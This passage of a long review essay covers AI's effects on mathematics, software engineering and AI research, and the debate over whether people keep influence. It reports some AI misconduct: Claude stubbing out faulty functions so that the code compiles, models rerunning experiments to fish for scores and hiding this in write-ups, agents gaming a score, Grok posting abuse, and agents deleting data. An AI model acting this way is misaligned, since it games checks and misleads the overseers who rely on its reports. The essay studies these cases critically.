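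The proposal has to give young people a reason to spend years learning a difficult craft, as ownership did. Henry Bradford, another of the mathematicians who wrote in October, feared that this incentive may no longer exist. If departments adopt oral examinations and still can't attract good students, Etingof and Gerovitch will have been wrong about what motivates mathematicians. They concede that AI may eventually become better than people at choosing questions too. If so, discovery would no longer need human judgment, and their case would depend on the value of mathematics as part of human culture.

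### Braverman: what do we want to happen?

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians who ask "What will happen to mathematics?" are treating themselves as spectators. He thinks they should ask what they want to happen, because predicting the future is not the same as planning for it, and resignation spreads from person to person. Peter Thiel had made much the same complaint about Kurzweil's forecasts.

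Braverman argues that theorems have no value apart from the value people give them. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed, nobody would accuse appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. Likewise, mathematicians may decide that a proof matters less now that proofs are easy to produce. He also gives a practical reason to keep training mathematicians: a society that leaves most thinking to machines needs many people who can tell when the machines are wrong, and America has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians.

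No AI result can refute the claim that people decide what matters to people, but whether mathematicians can act on their decisions is much less certain. Henry Wilton, also writing in October, described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over centuries. OpenAI used up hundreds of them in a day without asking, and published its prompts for only ten results. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which asks that credit and responsibility stay with people. But OpenAI lists itself as the author of its papers, and Anthropic has listed Claude. If mathematicians can't get companies to name a responsible person or report their failures, they will control little beyond their own values.

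Individual mathematicians have more freedom, and Tao and Taylor are both taking an active part. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invites others to use AI to explore a solved problem for the sake of human understanding. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI to check his own papers in Lean and explains how any mathematician can do the same.

### Grief, and a smaller field

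Other mathematicians mainly feel a loss. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Aaronson expects never again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists. The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

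These mathematicians can understand what mathematics is for and still grieve. Many people became mathematicians because they love solving problems that nobody else has solved, and a job explaining AI's solutions would not replace that. Comparisons with games offer only limited comfort. Go players still compete with each other although machines play better, because a game is a contest between people. But a theorem, as djbinder notes, stays proved. People who solve a known problem again for pleasure can't be the first to solve it.

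Aaronson's prediction would fail if people kept finding important proofs that the best AI systems had failed to find. People could still find such proofs among the more than 3,000 problems the October run left unsolved, but later models will be run on them too. Whether the field shrinks is a separate question, because universities also employ mathematicians to teach. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that endowments reserved for mathematics pay for some posts, and that mathematics graduates have usually found good jobs elsewhere. They also report that some young people are having second thoughts about entering the field. Doctoral applications over the next few years should show how many.

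## Programming and AI research: from doing the work to supervising it

Programming changed in 2026 about as quickly as mathematics did, but many programmers began supervising AI's work rather than only watching it. In the 2000s, people mostly expected something else. Some thought that people and computers would work best as a team, as they then did in chess. Others, including the Singularity Institute in its plan of 2000, expected a program to improve itself until it no longer needed its programmers.

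### What happened to the chess teams

Garry Kasparov lost a chess match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he promoted a form of the game in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary PCs. In "The Chess Master and the Computer" (2010), Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the programs to analyze the right positions deeply. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Average Is Over* (2013), treated teams of people and computers as a model for well-paid work in general.

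The advantage didn't last. A person helps a chess program only by overruling it and being right. Suppose the two disagree about ten moves. If the person is right about six, the team plays better than the program alone. Once the program has improved so much that the person is right about only two, the program plays better alone, unless the person can tell which two.

Today's chess programs are far stronger than any grandmaster. In correspondence chess, players can consult programs for days before each move, and nearly all top-level games are drawn, which leaves little room for human skill. Large freestyle tournaments became rare in the 2010s, so nobody knows exactly when people stopped being useful.

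Chess shows that a team of people and programs can be the best arrangement for years and then lose that place, even though the people play as well as ever. It is weaker evidence about other work, because the rules of chess define winning and a program can learn from millions of games against itself. A programmer often has to find out what the customer wants, which is much slower.

### METR's trials with developers

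*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) found that experienced developers worked faster without AI. The trial followed 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

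The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, so the trial is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, but METR (2026) thought that developers were probably faster with AI by then, and that the experiment could no longer measure how much faster.

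Measuring the gain was difficult because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the measured one. Developers' own estimates are not a reliable alternative, because in the first trial they were off by almost 40 percentage points.

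### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. It used to crash and leak memory, partly because it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig between 3 and 14 May 2026. This cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so the company had an interest in the project looking good.

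Sumner spent most of the 11 days supervising. He began with a three-hour conversation with Claude about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which Claude turned into a rulebook. One copy of Claude then wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked only for faults, and another made the corrections. Sumner tried this procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of fixing the code himself. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude were disrupting each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that would compile into a runnable program, and Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. So Sumner told the copies reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

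Sumner could not have read all the new code. Claude wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and someone who carefully reviewed 400 lines an hour would need about a year of full-time work to read the 780,000 lines of Rust that Bun now contains. He compared parts of the old and new code himself, checked that the reviewers were catching real differences, and otherwise relied on Bun's tests, which make more than a million separate checks. Before accepting the new version, he made sure the tests were really running.

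Nineteen known errors still got past the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's old code carried out a necessary step inside a check that ran in every version of the program. Rust removes that kind of check from the version users get, so the step disappeared too. The error was easy to miss because the developers' own version worked.

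In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz points out that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing whether it will work. Few companies have all of these. A rewrite is also unusually easy to check, because the old program defines what the new one should do.

Anthropic was already using the Rust version in one of its own products in June, but ordinary users had to wait for the stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), which came out on 20 August, 98 days after Sumner accepted the port. That release included many other changes, so the delay was not all due to the rewrite. But people seem to have had trouble keeping up with the AI's output. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 unfinished proposals from Bun's AI account on 9 July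 and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, found more than 5,000 open proposals in the whole project. The article also quotes Sumner as saying that most now come from "Claude prompting Claude", so people were by then supervising AI systems that supervised other AI systems.

### Why people are bad at watching reliable machines

Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. Norman Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer jump around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They began to miss noticeably more of the double jumps within half an hour.

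People also watch less carefully when a machine seems dependable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system managed the engines. Volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. Better AI could make this worse, because a programmer who finds a mistake in one of every thousand pieces of code, rather than one in ten, will probably stop looking.

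In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a further problem. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something unusual happens. But taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, and people keep that skill only by practising, which automation gives them less chance to do. When Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator without automation, the pilots still handled the controls well but did worse at the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of where they were.

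Programmers may never acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had saved hardly any time. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

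Sumner was in a good position to supervise because he had written the first version of Bun by hand over a year. He also had plenty to correct, and tests flagged most failures, so he didn't have to watch the screen constantly. A programmer who starts out supervising AI won't have his experience and, in many jobs, won't have such tests either. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan advises people to master a task before handing it to AI. This is sensible advice, but an employer with a tight deadline has little reason to pay for the time it takes to learn the task.

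### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI companies also use AI to develop better AI. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, a small METR team examined how much this had accelerated research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

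The published estimate comes from an index that combines the results of many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the speed-up as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

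Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. The published figures support the 80% much less strongly than the claim that progress has sped up, and outsiders mostly have to take the 80% on trust.

Several experts changed their minds because of this report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised. The data from released models alone could still be explained as one sudden jump, but the unreleased models made that explanation much harder to sustain.

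If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' work by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

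Researchers also need computers to test their methods. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much labour at the start, rising to about ten times because researchers use up the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times faster, which is close to Cotra's figure, but METR's first trial is a good reason not to rely on the staff's estimate. Nobody has measured whether labour and experiments matter equally.

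The amount of code that researchers produce is a poor guide to how much research they get done. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, examined Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If half of every project is work other than coding, even instant coding can only double the researchers' output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that they are writing code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa argues that they can test more ideas, but that the extra ideas may be worth less than the ones they would have tested anyway. Others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

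Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also thinks the acceleration is real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says it began in about the summer of 2026, attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors, and gives the acceleration as a reason to slow down.

### Agents that work alone

At Anthropic, people still direct the research. The research group Epoch AI tested what AI can discover without human direction. It gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. It compared their results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

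*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% at equal training time, because it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though their training data probably included it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

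Both of the original models also exaggerated their results. They repeatedly trained nearly identical models, which raises the best score by luck alone. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will average about one and a half points above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A supervisor who read only the write-up would be misled, but checking every run would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

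In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. They were well placed to judge, though they may have favoured their own approach.

Agents did much better on problems that people had already defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

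| Study | What people provided | How they judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ten defined faults | A score for each fault | Agents beat 28 researchers' ideas |
| Owen and Bye | A score to improve | The score, minus lucky reruns | 15% of the human gain for one model, none for the other |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two open questions | The original researchers' opinion | Both results rejected |
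| METR | Continuous direction | An index of test scores | Progress about twice as fast |

Most of this fits Narayanan's view that AI is much better at work whose results someone can check. Testing a program gives a result within minutes, and developers can use millions of such results to train a model. It may take years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and experts may still disagree.

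Epoch's result fits less well, because its agents had a clear score and still failed. They needed a new idea that worked as well as one of the year's better human methods, and each attempt took a lot of computing. Chen's agents worked on small models, where experiments take much less. A clear measure of success probably helps most when an agent has enough computing to fail hundreds of times.

The studies of agents and the study of Anthropic are compatible, because AI can double the pace of a laboratory by running experiments for people who know which ones to run, even if it would choose badly by itself. METR also studied newer models than the two that failed Epoch's test.

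### Will people keep the job of judging?

Narayanan expects people to spend less time building AI systems and more time evaluating them. He compares this to moving from rowing boats to steering ships, where the engine does the heavy work and the crew decides where to go. He thinks coding was only about a third of the job in software to begin with. The rest is mostly deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it, and he thinks that part is growing.

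AI could take over part of the work of judging which ideas to test without getting any better at it. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI system's. The AI would need about 50 experiments to find a good idea, instead of 5. The extra 45 hardly matter if each costs a dollar, but at a million dollars each they would add $45 million. Good judgment is therefore worth less when experiments are cheap, but it still matters for the largest training runs.

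People also keep turning judgments into measurements. Someone had to define flattery before Chen's agents could reduce it. Each new test gives AI another problem it can work on alone, but the tests don't stay useful for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Epoch's agents found a way to raise a score without improving anything. Evaluators will therefore still have work to do for a while.

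Part of a researcher's judgment is predicting which experiments will work. A laboratory has records of thousands of experiments that did or didn't, and a model could learn from them, much as chess programs learned to judge positions that once seemed to need a grandmaster's intuition. People's advantage at such predictions will probably shrink. Judgment also includes deciding what the research is for, such as whether to make a model faster or safer, and people can't settle that from records of past experiments.

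Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test with new models. Newer models may already have seen descriptions of the human method, so a fair repeat needs a human method they haven't seen. If a model matched that method and honestly reported how many times it had rerun its experiments, that would be strong evidence that AI no longer needs people to choose its experiments.

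## Two accounts from 2025: people stay in charge, or slowly lose influence

Programmers and AI researchers already spend much of their time directing AI and checking its work. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), predicted that this supervisor role would spread to most jobs over several decades and leave people in control. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (January 2025), argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government little by little, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

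### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so a technology they call "normal" can still be a major one. They separate the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. Adoption is the slowest, because it can require new habits, kinds of organisation and laws. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained very little. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

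Adoption is slower still where mistakes can hurt people. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed.

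The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, disputes this last example in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group argues that self-driving cars took decades because AI needed far more practice than a person does, and that future AI may not. This is a good answer on how long machines need to learn, but faster learning won't make parliaments pass laws any sooner.

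### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that control depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that a machine would not gain control just by being more intelligent than people. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is another tool, so AI working alone should be compared with people who use AI. They expected AI alone to win easily at only a few real-world tasks. They predicted, for example, that it would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

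Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power than try to give powerful systems good goals, as much AI safety research does. An AI system would get access only to what its task requires, and designers would make its actions reversible where they could. Auditors would inspect the system, and it would shut down automatically if it crossed a set limit. People would increasingly work at specifying tasks and overseeing the results, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines.

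"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every decision. Either that person would approve decisions without properly checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. Kulveit and colleagues agree that strict oversight is a competitive disadvantage, but they doubt that looser oversight would be enough, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.

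"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that few tasks would resemble chess, where people can no longer improve on the machine's moves. Mathematics in 2026 is evidence against that prediction, because people added little to most of OpenAI's October proofs after choosing the problems.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that governments, companies and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. It is also because these institutions need human work and thought, which is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society where they didn't. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their labour. Cultures also depend on people, since an ideology that ruins its believers eventually has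 no one left to spread it.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions stop needing people. People also lose deliberate forms of influence such as strikes, which have no effect if the employer can replace the strikers with software. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, since the owners still have less and less reason to care about everybody else.

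Both outcomes leave people in the spectator role. In the milder one, people grow richer but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

### A state that no longer depends on wages

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If it bans protests and a tenth of its workers go on strike or leave the country, it loses $8 billion a year. Now suppose AI does nearly all the work, so that $95 billion comes from taxes on AI companies and only $5 billion from taxes on wages. If a tenth of the workers leave, the government loses $0.5 billion. It also has less reason to pay for schools, because little of its revenue now depends on skilled workers.

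Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without satisfying taxpayers. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces would remove that limit too.

The state could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Bill Hibbard and others who expected AGI to bring a life of leisure were counting on something like this. Kulveit and colleagues think this remedy would move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the government for their income but it would no longer need their taxes.

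This is a real danger, but the oil comparison doesn't show that it is inevitable. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, although it was already one when it found the oil. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. So votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. But most voters today work or depend on someone who does, and they expect to be pensioners one day. No country has tested whether elections would still protect people if hardly anyone's work mattered.

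Trouble in one institution can also spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and then make more money under the friendlier laws they win. A government powerful enough to protect human culture from AI could also decide what people may say.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes things worse. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause major conflict before the most advanced systems arrive, and that conflict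 might slow, redirect or reverse the trend.

Kulveit and colleagues had partly answered this in their original paper. They accept that people may notice what is happening, but expect those who resist to lose out to competitors who don't. The institutions people would use to resist, such as the state, would be under the same pressure. This explains why resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that a believable scenario should include some. Conflict doesn't necessarily slow a technology, though. In Jedlička's own example, the success of the atomic bomb led governments to spend more on military research.

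The timing of wage changes could also weaken resistance. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simple model, based on one of Korinek and Suh's growth models, in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If wages follow this path, people will have the least reason to complain while employers still need them.

### Measuring the speed of adoption

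The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they added that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, on any given day, almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer them.

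The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, not the average ones, set the pace. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. In its own scenario, only AI companies, governments and armed forces really matter.

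In response, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but for tasks such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and 76% figures are so far apart that the two surveys must have asked about different things. Neither survey shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of what a chatbot wrote.

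Figures from 2026 are consistent with both accounts. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives who used AI did so for only about 4% of a 40-hour week. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $30 billion, 300 times its 2023 level. The AI Futures Project considers what people will pay the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. But $30 billion is only about 0.03% of world output, and a few companies can spend heavily on AI while most people's work hardly changes.

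In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs. Economic growth had been average, US unemployment was below 5%, and even some occupations that seemed easy to automate were growing. Their economic forecast has therefore held up so far.

However, slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because their mechanism would work over 40 years as well as over four. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* similarly suggests that "normal" seems the wrong word if Narayanan expects AI to become able to replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades. He and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. People could still lose their influence after decades of supervising AI.

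### How often people let a chatbot decide

The best evidence on individual users comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published in January 2026. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users seem to have sent unchanged.

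Severe cases were much more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, but they made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations overall. However, ChatGPT alone has a few hundred million conversations a day, according to the AI Futures Project. If one in 2,000 were severe, 200 million conversations a day would include 100,000 severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also found that these conversations became more common over time, and that users rated them more highly than others. The increase may partly reflect a change in who uses Claude. The ratings are more worrying, because a company that trains its chatbot to please users has a reason to make it more willing to decide for them, which is the kind of incentive Kulveit and colleagues describe. However, Sharma and colleagues measured the risk in each conversation, not what happened to the users afterwards. Their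 study also offers little evidence about companies, where a single manager can hand thousands of decisions to AI at once.

### Does competition remove people or keep them?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to keep people in charge, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo expanded cautiously and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed. Uber neglected safety and had to sell its self-driving business.

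They admit that social media turned out differently. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on algorithms to choose what users see, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car hits someone, everyone knows which company to blame, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. A gradual loss of influence would be at least as hard to trace to any one product. Even an obvious failure may do a company little harm. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

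In the 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave a more specific reason for companies to keep people involved. If an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks, a company can hand those over completely as long as they are always the same 70%, but if the failures are random, someone has to check everything. His team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy had risen dramatically, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Some companies that rushed to automate their work have since run into problems, such as agents deleting important data.

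This gives companies a selfish reason to employ supervisors, but only while AI is unreliable. Supervisors are also likely to pay less attention when errors are rare, as the studies of aircraft automation found.

Even perfect supervision of AI might not keep people in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without AI gaining it. For example, a bank might fully control the AI that approves its loans, while its customers can no longer find anyone who can explain or change a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether organisations can control their AI, while Kulveit and colleagues ask whether ordinary people can still control the organisations.

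### What Narayanan changed in 2026

Narayanan accepted in his talk that AI was improving very quickly at software engineering and AI research. He still expected adaptation, the last and slowest stage of adoption, to take decades, and said it had barely begun even in software.

His view of recursive self-improvement changed more. In September 2025 he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near achieving it. By July 2026 he called it achievable in the laboratory and discussed what would follow if a company managed it within a year. He argued that it wouldn't automatically produce humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence. Even an AI that designed its own successor would have to wait for clinical trials before it could cure cancer. But he limited his forecast to a world without a sudden break from the past, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of such a break.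 He and Kapoor had already conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before makes a break harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that one has occurred.

Narayanan's claims about creativity were soon outdated. He said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between unrelated problems that people associate with great discoveries. Three months later, OpenAI's model made such a connection by using Roman Sauer's trick on two very different problems. However, Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on open-ended research questions, which fits his view better.

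Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent with their argument, which is about adoption. It also means that only evidence about how people and organisations use AI can prove them wrong, and such evidence arrives slowly.

### Whether institutions can hold the line

Both accounts depend heavily on governments. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that an attacker can misuse AI immediately, without waiting for its slow adoption. They want governments to prepare by protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This requires only ordinary policymaking, not emergency powers, but they concede that "we are not great at normal policymaking." They had yet to see concrete action from the American federal government even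 on transparency rules and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support.

That admission weakens their forecast, which assumes that regulation will reinforce human control where markets don't. They can reply that their essay was always partly advice, and that people will stay in charge only if they choose to. This is reasonable as advice, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because any failure could be blamed on people who ignored the advice.

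By July 2026 Narayanan was warning about an outcome close to the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. He said that if AI systems owned and ran companies, and hired and fired people, the result would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems had good goals. He thinks societies can refuse to allow this through hard political work. Kulveit and colleagues think any company or country that refuses will be at a disadvantage against those that don't. They propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. If those figures kept rising in industries where regulators required human control, Narayanan's confidence that societies can refuse would be hard to defend.

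## Company leaders: what OpenAI and Anthropic promised and later revised

Whether people stay in charge of AI depends partly on what a few companies choose to do. The leaders of two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have explained their intentions in public for years. They still promise that AGI will bring great benefits to everyone, but they have changed their minds about who should pay for it, how much it will change ordinary life and, in 2026, how fast they should develop it.

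### A company without shareholders

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its donors, including Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The founders encouraged their researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. They wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", so people would still decide what to do and have more power to do it. They gave no date for human-level AI and thought its potential benefits and harms were equally hard to imagine.

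In 2017 Altman still presented OpenAI's lack of shareholders as a safeguard. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues that the non-profit should keep control of OpenAI, quotes him as saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and its business is now a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders as well as a stated public purpose.

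Some evidence supported this change. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that around 2017 several of the company's projects kept improving as they used more computing power, and that it then sought much more computing power than it had originally planned. That explains why OpenAI needed more money, but it could also have left the largest models to others. It ruled this out in its 2018 Charter, writing that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence on how AGI affects society.

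OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised that everyone would benefit from such systems but did not say what people would do once machines were better at most jobs. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge for itself how likely a rival was to succeed and whether it was careful enough.

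OpenAI's promise to stop competing becomes harder to keep as several companies approach AGI together. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the earlier promise. The closest he came was saying that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other AGI projects before going further. He cited no evidence that the earlier promise had been a mistake.

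### Half the price every two years

Altman described the economic benefits in a 2021 essay called "Moore's Law for Everything". He imagined housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000 after ten years. He expected many kinds of labour to become almost worthless, so he proposed taxing large companies and land and sharing the money among all American adults. He thought people would still find new jobs, as they had after earlier technological revolutions, and would have much more freedom to choose them.

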